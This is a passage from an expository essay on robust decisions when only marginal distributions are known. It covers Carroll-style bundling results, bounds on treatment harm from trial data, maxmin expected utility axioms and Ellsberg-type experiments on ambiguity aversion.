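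Suppose a seller knows only that buyers value each ticket at $50 on average and at most $100. Many values could lie just below any fixed price, so the best fixed price guarantees only about $8.60 per ticket. She can do better with a random price p between a and $100, with density proportional to 1/p. A buyer with value v above a then pays (v − a)/ln(100/a) on average, and a buyer with a lower value pays nothing. This formula is linear in v and negative below a, so average revenue is at least (50 − a)/ln(100/a) for any distribution with a mean of $50. This bound is highest when it equals a, at about $18.70 per ticket. If she knew that values were evenly spread between $0 and $100, she could guarantee $25.

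In Che and Zhong's general model, the seller knows the mean value of each good and the spread of the total value of each group of goods. Her best policy is to sell each group as a bundle at its own random price. If she knows the spread of each good's value, each group is a single good and she sells separately. If she knows only the spread of the total value of everything, she sells one grand bundle. They also prove that splitting a group lowers the guarantee, as does merging two groups unless they have the same relative spread in the worst case. The tickets are such an exception, since a random price for the pair guarantees as much as two separate ones. Not knowing the correlation therefore favours selling separately only when what the seller knows is about each good separately. *Robust Optimality of Bundling Goods Beyond Finite Variance* (2025) discusses Carroll's theorem alongside results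 that favour bundles, including one for goods whose joint distribution stays the same when their labels are swapped.

The best way to sell also depends on the seller's objective. Wang (2024), in *Semi-Separable Mechanisms in Multi-Item Robust Screening*, considers a seller who knows only the range of each good's value and wants to guarantee the largest possible share of what she could have earned with full information. Suppose a vase is worth exactly $100 to the buyer and a painting is worth anything from $1 to $100. If she sold only the painting, she could guarantee at most about 18% of its value. If she prices the painting the same way and sells the vase for $100, she is guaranteed 59% of the combined value. But the certain $100 from the vase means that low values of the painting barely matter, so she does better to draw the painting's price at random only from the range between about $28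 and $100, which raises the guaranteed share to 78%.

Wang calls such a mechanism *semi-separable*. What the buyer gets and pays for each good depends only on her value for that good, but the seller uses the ranges of all the goods when she designs the price lotteries. He proves that a semi-separable mechanism is optimal for this objective. Fully separate selling remains optimal if the seller instead minimises her largest shortfall in dollars from the full-information revenue, because dollar shortfalls add up across goods and percentages don't.

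### Screening only what the designer has beliefs about

Zhang and Zhou (2025) study a more general problem in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*. A designer has beliefs about only part of an agent's private information, and her payoff depends only on that part. A *knowledge-based mechanism* uses only that part too. Her average payoff from it is the same under every joint distribution consistent with her beliefs, but by ignoring the rest of the information she may give up a useful way to sort agents.

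A seller may know the distribution of a buyer's total value for several goods but not how that total divides among them. If every division is possible, selling only the full bundle is robustly optimal. In the worst case, each buyer values all the goods equally, so the seller learns nothing more by offering them separately.

The result fails if some divisions of a buyer's total value between the goods are impossible. Suppose that half of buyers value two goods at (1, 1), and the rest value them at (1, 0) or (0, 1), in unknown proportions. Selling the bundle for 1 earns 1 per buyer. Charging 1 for each good earns 2 from each (1, 1) buyer and 1 from each of the others, an average of 1.5 whatever the proportions. If the other buyers could also have values such as (0.5, 0.5), they might buy nothing at separate prices of 1, and the bundle would be optimal again.

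Zhang and Zhou prove that, with finitely many outcomes and finitely many values of the known part, a knowledge-based mechanism is optimal under two conditions. First, the people who share the same known information are all tempted by at most one lie, which may include walking away. Second, for any two people in such a group, the group also includes everyone with preferences in between. The (1, 0) and (0, 1) buyers violate the second condition because no buyer has preferences between theirs. Together, the conditions ensure that each group contains one person whose incentives are the hardest to satisfy, so a mechanism that satisfies her also satisfies the rest of the group.

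Zhang and Zhou apply a related argument to public services that don't involve payments. A government knows how the need for housing and the need for health care are distributed, but not how each person weighs one against the other, and its objective doesn't depend directly on those weights. If it knew the weights, it would usually do better by linking the two services, for instance by capping a weighted total of what each person receives. Without that knowledge, separate programmes are optimal if the two needs are independent. Truthful reporting is hardest to ensure for someone who puts housing first and uses health care only to break ties. She reports her housing need truthfully only if the housing programme alone gives her no reason to lie. Zhang and Zhou also show by example that Carroll's theorem can fail without payments. Separate programmes are still optimal, however, if the government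 knows neither the weights nor the correlation between the two needs.

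## Choosing a treatment from trial data

Statisticians give each patient two *potential outcomes*: Y₁ is what would happen with the treatment, and Y₀ is what would happen without it. Only one of these ever happens to a given patient. A doctor choosing a treatment therefore cannot learn how the two are related by observing both in the same patients, as a seller of tea and cake could by asking the same customers how much they value each.

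A randomised trial shows the distributions of Y₁ and Y₀ but not their coupling, however large the trial is. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so the treated patients are a representative sample of the whole group, and their outcomes show the distribution of Y₁ for everyone. The untreated patients' outcomes show the distribution of Y₀ in the same way. For some conditions, researchers can observe both outcomes in the same patient by giving a drug one month and a placebo the next, but they must assume that the two months are otherwise alike. They cannot do this if the outcome is death.

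Suppose that 60% of treated patients survive and 50% of untreated patients do. Let h be the share of patients the treatment harms, meaning those who would survive without it but die with it.

| | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would survive treated | 0.5 − h | 0.1 + h | 0.6 |
| Would die treated | h | 0.4 − h | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds place h, the share of patients the treatment kills, between 0 and 0.4. The trial would produce the same results whether the treatment saves 10% of patients and harms nobody (h = 0) or saves 50% and kills 40% (h = 0.4).

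### Average survival needs only the marginals

A decision-maker who cares only about average survival can ignore h. The treatment saves a fraction 0.1 + h of patients and kills a fraction h, so the net gain is 0.1 under every coupling. More generally, E[Y₁ − Y₀] = E[Y₁] − E[Y₀], so the maxmin rule selects the same policy as maximizing expected welfare, even when policies can treat some groups of patients and not others.

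Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, let the loss from a decision depend on all of a person's potential outcomes, including those that never happen. They prove that trial data can determine how any two policies compare if and only if this loss is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome. For example, a judge may release a defendant, supervise him or detain him until trial. A penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released depends on one potential outcome, so the marginals determine its average. An extra penalty for releasing someone who would have offended if released but not if supervised depends on two, so its average depends on their joint distribution, which the trial data do not determine.

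Koch and Imai show that, with only two options, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some loss that depends only on what actually happens. In a choice between treating and not treating, a special concern about harm therefore either leaves the ranking unchanged or makes it depend on the coupling.

Average welfare can also depend on the coupling if the policy will reach people unlike those in the trial. In *Externally Valid Treatment Choice*, Adjaho and Christensen (2022) consider every population within a given Wasserstein distance of the trial population. If only outcomes can shift, the worst case lowers the average welfare of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy in the trial is still best. If patients' characteristics can shift too, the coupling matters. For example, if a policy treats people over 65, the most damaging shift takes people who would gain a lot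 from the treatment and makes them just young enough to miss it. Who those people are depends on Y₁ and Y₀ together. They offer several assumptions that would determine the coupling, and a criterion that uses the least favourable coupling.

### Harm and the median gain

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example from online testing in which the old and new versions of a page both have a 50% click rate. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of the users to click and the other half not to. Kallus therefore argues that a zero average effect does not show that a change is harmless.

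The size of a typical person's gain is just as uncertain. Suppose that remaining survival is spread evenly between 0 and 10 years for untreated patients and between 1 and 11 years for treated patients. The average gain is one year, and if every patient keeps the same rank, everyone gains exactly one year. But the half of patients who would live more than five years untreated might each lose four years, while the other half gain six. A tiny change to this coupling moves the median gain close to −4 or to 6, which are the Makarov bounds for the median. The treatment could harm almost 90% of patients, if they each lose a few days and the other 10% gain about ten years.

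### Counting a harm as worse than a benefit forgone

Many people think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient than to fail to save one. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, build this view into the welfare function. Saving a patient counts for u_g and killing one counts for −u_l, with u_l larger than u_g. If the treatment itself costs nothing, the average gain from treating is

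u_g × (average effect) − (u_l − u_g) × h.

In the example, let a benefit count for 1 and a harm for 1.5. The gain is then 0.1 − 0.5h.

| Share harmed | Coupling | Gain from treating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Comonotone | +0.1 |
| 0.2 | Independent | 0 |
| 0.4 | Countermonotone | −0.1 |

Withholding the treatment gives a gain of 0, so the maxmin rule is to withhold it, even though the treatment raises survival by ten percentage points. The rule would permit the treatment only if it raised survival to at least two thirds.

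Someone who believes that a harm is worse than a benefit forgone has reason to accept this. She hasn't overlooked average survival, because she isn't trying to maximise it, and the trial doesn't rule out that the treatment kills 40% of patients. Her preferences aren't incoherent either. Koch and Imai report that they derive preferences of this kind in a companion paper, from a generalised version of the standard axioms of expected utility.

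Patients may see it differently. None of them knows whether the treatment would save or kill them, but each has a 60% chance of surviving with it and a 50% chance without it, so a patient who mainly wants to live would choose it. Withholding the treatment lowers every patient's chance of survival in order to respect a distinction between deaths that nobody can ever observe.

The coupling that gives −0.1 is also implausible. At h = 0.4, no patient would die both with and without the treatment, and the treatment would change the outcome for 90% of patients. Factors such as age and the severity of the illness usually affect survival with or without treatment. If patients who would survive without treatment are at least as likely as the others to survive with it, h is at most 0.2, and treating is never worse than withholding treatment.

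The maxmin choice can also depend on how the decision-maker scores harm. Suppose she scores each survivor as 1 and subtracts an extra 0.5 for each patient whom the treatment kills. Withholding is then worth 0.5, and treating is worth 0.6 − 0.5h, where h is the share of patients whom the treatment kills. Treating could be worth as little as 0.4, so she withholds. Suppose instead that she adds 0.5 for each patient whom she saves from harm by not treating. Withholding is then worth 0.5 + 0.5h, which could be as low as 0.5, and treating is worth 0.6, so she treats. The difference between the two options is the same under both methods at every value of h, so an expected-welfare maximiser would make the same choice either way, but the maxmin choice changes.

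Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring each policy's largest possible loss relative to a named alternative. The best policy here is to withhold treatment if the alternative is treating nobody, and to treat if the alternative is treating everybody. The two options tie under the minimax regret criterion, which compares each policy with whichever option is actually better, because each could be worse than the other by 0.1. When they applied the method to an invasive heart procedure, the recommended rules varied substantially with the alternative and with the weight on harm. A penalty on killing seems closer to what "do no harm" means than a credit for not killing, but the recommendation depends on which one the decision-maker chooses.

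Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different objection, that minimising harm can give a doctor circular preferences among treatments. In their hypothetical example, the patients have latent tuberculosis, and the table lists the outcomes from worst to best.

| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1/6 | | |
| TB resistant to strong antibiotics | | 1/2 | |
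| TB resistant to weak antibiotics | | | 5/6 |
| Latent TB | 5/6 | | |
| Cure with side effects | | 1/2 | |
| Cure without side effects | | | 1/6 |

Suppose a doctor changes treatment whenever at least as many patients would gain as would lose. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, so she adopts strong antibiotics. Between 1/2 and 2/3 do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, so she changes again. But between 2/3 and 5/6 do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so she returns to no treatment. These ranges hold under every coupling, so she would keep cycling through the three options even if she knew the coupling. If the six outcomes are scored 1 to 6 from worst to best, all three options average 3.5, and a doctor who compares averages has no reason to change treatment.

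This is consistent with Koch and Imai's claim that such preferences are coherent. The doctor's preferences form a circle because she measures harm against a new standard after each change. If she always measures it against no treatment, weak antibiotics come last. If she always measures it against strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics come first or tie for first. A fixed standard makes her consistent, but her ranking then depends on which treatment she started from.

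### Policies based on quantiles of individual gain

Cui and Han (2025), in *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, worry that a few people with very large gains can make the average gain positive in a group where most people lose. Their policymaker instead chooses a quantile τ and treats a group of similar people if the τ-quantile of their individual gains is at least zero. At τ = 0.25 she is prudent and treats only if about three quarters or more of the group would not lose. At τ = 0.5 she follows the majority, as if people voted for the treatment whenever they gained from it. At τ = 0.75 she is, in Cui and Han's word, negligent, because she treats even if only a quarter of the group gains.

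This differs from comparing the same quantile of treated and untreated outcomes, which requires only the marginals. In the example of remaining years of life, every quantile is one year higher with treatment. But the median patient with treatment may not be the median patient without it, so the comparison does not show how many people gain.

Since the quantile of individual gains depends on the coupling, the data give only a lower and an upper bound on it for each group. Under the maxmin rule, the policymaker treats a group only if the lower bound is at least zero. Cui and Han consider this rule "overly pessimistic", a criticism they trace to Leonard Savage, and minimise the largest regret instead. When the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, their policymaker treats if the upper bound is further from zero. The median gain in remaining life lies between −4 and 6 years,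 so a policymaker following the maxmin rule withholds the treatment. One following Cui and Han's rule treats, because treating could be wrong by at most 4 years and withholding by up to 6. Treating a random 60% of the group would lower the largest regret to 2.4 years.

Bounds from the marginals alone tend to be wide, so Cui and Han also calculate bounds that assume people with better outcomes without treatment tend to have better outcomes with it. They apply both kinds of bounds to a US job-training study of 9,223 adults, of whom 6,133 received training. The outcome was earnings over the next 30 months, and the groups were defined by sex, education and previous earnings. For six workers, they report these bounds on the 25th percentile of the gain, on the paper's earnings scale.

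| Worker | Marginals only | Train? | With positive dependence | Train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14.27 to 0.69 | No | −1.44 to 0.83 | No |
| 2 | −8.07 to 0.40 | No | −0.37 to 0.45 | Yes |
| 3 | −7.17 to 3.69 | No | 0.13 to 0.44 | Yes |
| 4 | −2.50 to 6.75 | Yes | −2.23 to −0.02 | No |
| 5 | −5.88 to −4.44 | No | −3.09 to −2.48 | No |
| 6 | 3.70 to 15.12 | Yes | −3.21 to −1.19 | No |

The assumption reverses the decision for four of the six workers. However, an extra assumption can only narrow the true bounds, so each interval on the right should lie inside the one on the left. For workers 5 and 6 the two intervals do not overlap, which means the estimates contain large errors. The table is good evidence that the decision is sensitive to the analyst's assumptions, but not that any particular worker should be trained.

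Cui and Han's other application uses 5,735 critically ill patients, of whom 2,184 received a right heart catheter, an invasive diagnostic procedure. The outcome is the number of days until death within 30 days. As expected, the rule recommends the catheter most often at τ = 0.75. Recommendations based on the median gain are very similar to those based on the average, so a few extreme gains do not seem to determine the average. Doctors decided who received the catheter, although Cui and Han call this a randomised trial. Even the marginals therefore depend on the assumption that seven recorded characteristics, such as age and the estimated chance of survival, account for the doctors' choices.

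Simulations show how the regret rule can fail. In one, the true 25th percentile of the gain was −0.23, so the right decision was not to treat. The bounds assuming positive dependence, which held in this case, were −0.68 and 2.54. The rule recommended treatment in all 200 simulated samples of 1,000 people.

### How covariates narrow the bounds

Covariates are characteristics that researchers record before treatment, such as age or a blood test. They narrow the bounds in the same way that the age data narrowed the overlap between poverty and illness. Let μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) be the survival rates of patients with characteristics x when treated and untreated. Kallus proves that the tightest possible bounds on the share harmed are

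E[max(μ₀(X) − μ₁(X), 0)] ≤ h ≤ E[min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X))].

Suppose half of the patients in the survival example are frail. The treatment raises their survival rate from 10% to 30%, and the other half survive 90% of the time either way. The overall survival rates are still 50% without treatment and 60% with it. The treatment can harm at most 10% of the frail patients, because only 10% would survive without it, and at most 10% of the others, because only 10% of them die when treated. So the upper limit on the share of all patients harmed falls from 40% to 10%.

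If a harm still counts 1.5 times as much as a benefit, treating everyone now has a worst-case gain of 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so it is better than treating nobody. Treating only the frail patients is better still, and it saves just as many lives as treating everyone. The worst-case gain among frail patients is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, which is 0.075 averaged over all patients. Under the maxmin rule, the decision-maker would treat nobody if they knew only the overall rates, but would treat the frail patients once they also had data on this one well-chosen covariate.

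The upper bound falls when covariates predict survival well, and the lower bound rises when they pick out groups that do worse with the treatment. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) calculates bounds on the share of people whose business profits fell because of microcredit. In Egypt, covariates raised the lower bound from 0.8% to 24.9% and reduced the upper bound from 95.8% to 82.8%. In Bosnia, the lower bound rose only from 0.6% to 1.2%. The share harmed usually remains uncertain however many covariates there are. Kallus also proves that the data determine it exactly only if, for almost every kind of patient, the outcome with treatment or the outcome without it is certain.

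The bounds also depend on estimated survival rates, and errors in these estimates can make the bounds too narrow. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, simulated trials of 500 people in which the treatment harmed 0.1%. When they inserted one common learning algorithm's predictions directly into the formula, the lower and upper bounds averaged 2.5% and 11.7% and almost never contained the true share.

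They use the predictions only to sort patients into groups, and then calculate the bounds from the survival rates that the trial recorded in each group. Four groups are enough, one for each event that could be the most likely: surviving with the treatment, dying with it, surviving without it or dying without it. Within each group, the same term in the formula is the larger or the smaller one for every patient, so combining the patients does not widen the bounds. Poor predictions make the bounds wider but not wrong, apart from sampling error.

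*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) divides the harm a treatment does into a direct part and a part that works through an intermediate variable, as when a drug leads to weight gain that then damages the heart. Trials do not determine either part, so the paper derives Makarov bounds for each. Its estimators perform much better than estimates made by inserting predictions into the formulas, especially in small samples.

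Liang and Wu applied their method to a trial of HIV drugs that compared a combination of two drugs with one of them alone. The outcome was whether a patient's count of CD4 cells, which the virus destroys, had risen after about 20 weeks. The share of patients whose count rose was 11.9 percentage points higher with the combination. The analysis without covariates showed that the combination could have harmed between 0% and 43.6% of patients. Adding covariates lowered the upper limit to between 32% and 36%, depending on the learning algorithm.

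Even at the lowest of these limits, 31.7%, giving everyone the combination has a worst-case gain of 0.119 − 0.5 × 0.317 = −0.04 for a decision-maker who counts a harm as 1.5 times a benefit. She would give it to everyone only if she counted a harm as at most about 1.38 times a benefit, compared with 1.27 times without the covariates.

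## Ambiguity aversion, and alternatives to the maxmin rule

Under the maxmin rule, a doctor who weighs a harm 1.5 times as heavily as a benefit would refuse to give everyone the HIV combination, although it raised the CD4 count of more patients than the single drug did. A rule that leads to such decisions needs a justification, and the best-known one, a 1989 theorem about preferences, supports only part of the rule.

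### Axioms for judging by the worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begin with a decision-maker who ranks *acts*. An act gives her an outcome in each possible *state* of the world. In the running example, the state is the cell of the table to which a randomly chosen citizen belongs, and policy A is the act that yields 10 units if the citizen is poor and ill and nothing otherwise. A *mixture* of two acts is a lottery between them, so in every state it gives the outcome of the first act with some fixed probability and otherwise the outcome of the second. The axioms are:

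- She can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive.
- Her preferences are continuous. If she prefers f to g and g to h, she still prefers a mixture that is almost all f to g.
- They are monotone. An act with at least as good an outcome in every state is at least as good overall.
- She is not indifferent between all acts.
- *Certainty-independence*: she prefers f to g if and only if, for any constant act h, she prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h. A constant act has the same outcome in every state.
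- *Uncertainty aversion*: if she is indifferent between f and g, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions over states, called *priors*, such that she ranks each act f by

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Her preferences also determine C uniquely.

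To see where the minimum comes from, let V(f) be the constant utility that she likes exactly as much as f. Certainty-independence implies that V(λf + (1 − λ)h) = λV(f) + (1 − λ)V(h) for any constant h. Uncertainty aversion then makes V concave, meaning that a mixture of two acts is worth at least the weighted average of their values. A concave function that satisfies this equation is the minimum of a family of linear functions. Monotonicity rules out negative weights on states, and the weights add up to 1 because a constant must be worth itself. Each linear function is therefore an expected value under some probability distribution, and C is the set of these distributions.

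Expected-utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, which applies to mixtures with any act h, constant or not. Policies A and C both have a worst-case value of 0, so a maxmin decision-maker is indifferent between them. Under the stronger axiom, she would have to remain indifferent after mixing each with C, so a fair lottery between A and C would be worth the same as C alone. But the lottery guarantees 1.5, because A does well exactly when C does badly. Uncertainty aversion allows her to value this hedge. Mixing with a constant act, such as a grant of 2 units to everyone, provides no hedge. A fair lottery between A and the grant guarantees 1, and one between B and the grant guarantees 1.45, so she still prefers B to A after mixing each with the grant.

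### Which priors belong in the set

In the theorem, C describes the decision-maker's preferences. It could contain a single joint distribution, in which case she maximises expected welfare, or every distribution. Carroll interprets his seller's rule as extreme ambiguity aversion of this kind, in which her set of priors contains every coupling.

The prices she would pay for bets illustrate this. Suppose that her set of couplings is C and that a bet pays 1 unit if a randomly chosen citizen is ill. She would pay 0.3 for this bet and 0.7 for the opposite bet. The two prices add up to 1 because every coupling in C has the same share of ill people. She would pay 0 for a bet that the citizen is both poor and ill, and 0.7 for a bet against it. These prices add up to only 0.7, and the shortfall of 0.3 is the width of the range for the overlap t.

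Consider someone with the same data who believes that t lies between 0.1 and 0.2. She values the last two bets at 0.1 and 0.8. She also satisfies all the axioms, but she prefers policies A and C, each worth 1.0 to her, to B, which is worth 0.9. The axioms give no reason to favour the first decision-maker over the second.

Advice to use every coupling therefore needs another premise, for example that a public decision should rest only on the recorded data. That premise is plausible for an official who must defend her choice to people with different hunches about t, but less plausible for a doctor whose hunches are a kind of evidence because she has seen thousands of patients.

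### Bets on how two urns are related

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem became popular partly because it explains a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of red in the second urn can explain this, because if red is less likely than one half, black must be more likely. A maxmin decision-maker whose priors put the share of red anywhere from 40% to 60% values a bet on either colour at 0.4 in the second urn and 0.5 in the first.

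In Ellsberg's problem, the unknown is a single distribution, whereas a decision-maker who faces a coupling set doesn't know how two distributions go together. Epstein and Halevy (2017), in *Ambiguous Correlation*, tested whether people dislike this kind of ambiguity too. They told students at the University of British Columbia that each of two urns held two balls, each red or black, and that one ball would be drawn from each urn. Students could bet on the colour of the ball from one urn, or on whether the two balls had the same colour.

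Someone who strictly prefers "red from urn 1" to "same" and "black from urn 1" to "different" can't be ranking these bets by their probabilities, because the probabilities of red and black add up to 1, and so do those of "same" and "different". The natural explanation is that she worries more about how the urns are related than about what either one contains.

One group of students chose directly between bets. To distinguish a strict preference from indifference, Epstein and Halevy raised the prize on one bet from $25 to $26 and looked for students who still chose the other. A second group chose between each bet and a list of sure amounts, which showed roughly what each bet was worth to them.

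| | Direct choices (129 students) | Lists of sure amounts (74 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly prefer bets on one urn | 19.4% | 33.8% |
| Strictly prefer bets on both urns | 7.7% | 24.3% |
| Choices fit a definite belief about how the urns are related | 26.4% | 10.8% |
| No strict preference | 46.5% | 31.1% |

Careless answers would produce the first two patterns about equally often. In the direct choices the split was 25 students to 10, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. With the lists it was 25 to 18, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. So the direct choices are decent evidence that some people, though a minority, dislike not knowing how two things are related. Dislike of Ellsberg's unknown urn was more common, at 46.5% in the direct choices, and it did not significantly predict which students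 would depart from probabilities in the new bets.

A decision-maker who knew that each urn gave red half the time, and who allowed every coupling, would prefer betting on one urn far more strongly. That bet would win with probability ½, while "same" and "different" would each lose for certain under some coupling. The students did not know the contents of either urn, so all four bets were ambiguous to them. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of ambiguity and doesn't measure how people behave when they are sure of the marginals.

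### Ambiguity in both the prize and the odds

Eliaz and Ortoleva (2011), in *A Variation on Ellsberg*, asked 108 Caltech undergraduates about a bag of 60 chips, of which 20 were black and the other 40 were red or green in unknown proportions. They offered these bets, and also the same bets with red and green exchanged:

- known prize and odds: $20 if the chip is black
- unknown odds: $20 if it is red
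- unknown prize: a dollar for every red chip in the bag if it is black
- linked: a dollar for every red chip in the bag if it is red
- opposed: a dollar for every green chip in the bag if it is red

The analysis uses the 80 students whose choices were transitive. Of these, 84% preferred the fully known bet to the one with unknown odds, and 85% preferred it to the one with an unknown prize. But only half preferred it to the linked bet, in which both the prize and the odds were unknown. Of the 67 who disliked unknown odds, 40% preferred the linked bet to the fully known one.

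If the bag contains r red chips, the linked bet is worth r²/60 dollars on average and the opposed bet r(40 − r)/60. Someone who expects equal numbers of red and green chips, but is unsure of r, expects more than $6.67 from the linked bet and less from the opposed one. The fully known bet is worth $6.67 on average. Anyone with these beliefs who maximises expected winnings would choose the linked bet over the opposed one, so it isn't surprising that 34 of the 35 transitive students who compared the two did so.

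The preference for the linked bet over the known one is more informative. If the students' set of priors included every possible bag, the worst case would be a bag with no red chips, the linked bet would be worth nothing, and a maxmin decision-maker would choose the known bet. Eliaz and Ortoleva show that a risk-neutral maxmin decision-maker can rank the linked bet first and the unknown odds last only if the average of r² is at least 400 under every prior in her set. Each prior can make it likely that red is scarce, but it must also leave a fair chance that red is plentiful. The students' set of priors was therefore smaller than the set of all distributions consistent with what they had been told.

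*Multidimensional Ellsberg* (Eliaz and Ortoleva, 2016), the published version, adds uncertainty about the date of payment. Subjects preferred to have no uncertainty, but still preferred correlated uncertainty in several dimensions to uncertainty in just one.

### Avoiding ambiguity that can only help

In a third experiment, people disliked ambiguity even when it could not hurt them. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, recruited 880 Americans, representative in age and gender, and analysed the 708 who passed attention checks. Participants considered a bet that paid $3 if two balls drawn from an urn, with replacement, had the same colour. If a share p of the balls is red and the rest are blue, the probability of winning is p² + (1 − p)², which is ½ when p is ½ and higher otherwise. An urn with 60 red and 40 blue balls gives 52%. The ambiguous urn is therefore at least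 as good as one with equal numbers of each colour, whatever it contains.

Yet 44.6% of participants valued the two-ball bet more highly with the half-and-half urn than with the ambiguous one, and 54.9% valued a plain 50–50 bet more highly than the ambiguous two-ball bet. On average, participants valued the plain bet at $1.18 and the ambiguous one at $1.01.

Maxmin does not predict this. If both draws come from the same urn, the worst prior puts p at ½, and the ambiguous bet is worth as much as the 50–50 one. The ambiguous bet is worth more under models that also give weight to the best case.

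Misunderstanding seems to explain only part of the result. Jabarian and Lazarus asked 179 participants about urns with different limits on the number of red balls, and 147 correctly ranked the more lopsided urns at least as high as the others. Thinking about those urns first did not make people more willing to bet on the ambiguous one. However, the experiment couldn't rule out that participants imagined someone refilling the urn between draws. A maxmin decision-maker could then fear that the urn is mostly red for the first draw and mostly blue for the second, and would prefer the 50–50 bet. Some of the apparent dislike of harmless ambiguity may therefore be a fear about how the two draws are related.

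Taken at face value, though, the result counts against using experiments to defend the maxmin rule. Some people who turn down ambiguous bets are not guarding against a worst case, so the popularity of such choices only weakly supports a rule that guards against one. People also do not always depart further from expected utility when probabilities are unknown. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) found individual choices equally consistent with expected utility whether probabilities were known or unknown.

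### Neglect of correlation

Dislike of an unknown correlation is easy to confuse with *correlation neglect*, the habit of treating related things as independent. A reader neglects correlation if she counts the same wire story in three newspapers as three pieces of evidence. She has a definite but incorrect joint distribution in mind.

Neglecting correlation and worrying about unknown correlation lead to nearly opposite behaviour. With the three advisers who are each right 70% of the time, someone who neglects correlation follows the majority, while someone who worries about it follows a single adviser. In the poverty example, the first picks C and the second picks B.

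A warning that the advisers may have copied one another gives the first person a reason to change her mind. The second has already considered that, and only data on how often the advisers copied would help her. In Epstein and Halevy's experiment, a student who neglected correlation and thought red and black equally likely would have been indifferent among all four bets, so such neglect can't explain the strict preferences in the first row of the table.

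### Full confidence in one thing, total ignorance of another

Carroll raises the objection that his assumptions about the seller's knowledge are extreme, because the seller knows the distribution of values for each good perfectly but knows nothing about how the values are related. He answers that assuming perfect knowledge or complete ignorance of the joint distribution would also be extreme, that almost any particular assumption in between would be open to question, and that his is at least easy to state and has a simple solution.

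He also suggests that the combination may describe real shopkeepers. A manager can estimate how much customers value each item, but can't realistically think about the values of a thousand items jointly. If each item has ten possible values, describing the marginals takes 9,000 numbers and describing the joint distribution takes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

This second answer is good when there are many variables but weak when there are two, because a single survey that asked 1,000 people about both income and health would estimate t to within about one percentage point, and a government that can run two surveys can usually run one more. Until it does, treating the marginals as exact and the coupling as unknown is a fair approximation, since the two surveys may be off by a couple of points each, while t could lie anywhere in a range of 30 points.

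Carroll prefers not to take the model literally and regards the theorem mainly as a benchmark for identifying when a seller has no reason to bundle. That is a reasonable use for a theorem about pricing, but a regulator deciding on a vaccine mandate needs to know whether she should act on the rule, and she can't learn that from a benchmark.

### Pessimism that ignores the stakes

Suppose policy A yielded 1,000 units for each person who is both poor and ill, instead of 10. Its worst-case value would still be 0, so the maxmin rule would still choose B, which yields 0.9, even though A would be better at every overlap above 0.0009. A decision-maker who chooses B could give up as much as 299 units per person to insure against the possibility that fewer than one citizen in a thousand is both poor and ill.

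A defender can reply that if the decision maker finds such a small overlap implausible, she should leave it out of her set of priors, and the rule will then choose A. This reply defends the axioms but not the advice to use every coupling, because the set of all couplings includes t = 0 by definition. Once she starts to trim the set, she also has to decide where to stop, a difficulty that the set's natural boundaries seemed to avoid. The clearest remedy is more data that rule out some couplings, as the age records did when they raised the lower limit on t to 0.1.

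### Ties, and a second opinion from a model

The maxmin rule also treats some policies as equally good when it should prefer one. Policy A and doing nothing both have a worst-case value of 0, so the rule is indifferent between them, even though A is never worse and is better whenever anyone is both poor and ill.

Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026), in *Robust Procurement*, break such ties by having the designer first shortlist the policies with the highest guarantee, then pick the one that does best under her own conjectured model. They have in mind an expert who needs approval from a cautious authority, but the same procedure suits someone who has doubts about her own model.

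Suppose policy D gives everyone what both A and B would, yielding 0.9 + 10t, and policy E does the same with B and C, yielding 3.9 − 10t. Both guarantee 0.9. An analyst who conjectures independence (t = 0.12) chooses E, which she expects to yield 2.7 instead of 2.1. One who uses statistical matching by age (t = 0.18) expects the reverse and chooses D. Both analysts have the same guarantee, and their choices depend entirely on their models. If they can use lotteries, they no longer disagree, because a fair lottery between D and E guarantees 2.4 and is the only policy on the shortlist.

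In the paper's application, a buyer contracts with a supplier who knows his costs better than she does. Suppose q units are worth 10q − q²/2 to her and she conjectures that the cost per unit is uniformly distributed between 2 and 4. The best contract under that model buys 8 units from the cheapest supplier and only 4 from the most expensive, because buying less from expensive suppliers gives cheap ones less reason to pose as expensive. But if expensive suppliers turn out to be common, she will often buy too little. Shortlisted policies must guarantee 18, the most she can be sure of when the cost is 4, and this contract yields only 16 at that cost. The best shortlisted contract is the original with a minimum purchase of 6 units.

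Kang's quantity floor guards against an unknown coupling rather than unknown costs. When the good has a market that reveals demand, Mishra and colleagues find that regulating the price and regulating the quantity give the same guarantee, so the choice between them depends on the conjectured model. Under that model, regulating the quantity is better when the optimal markups are high, and regulating the price is better when demand is very uncertain.

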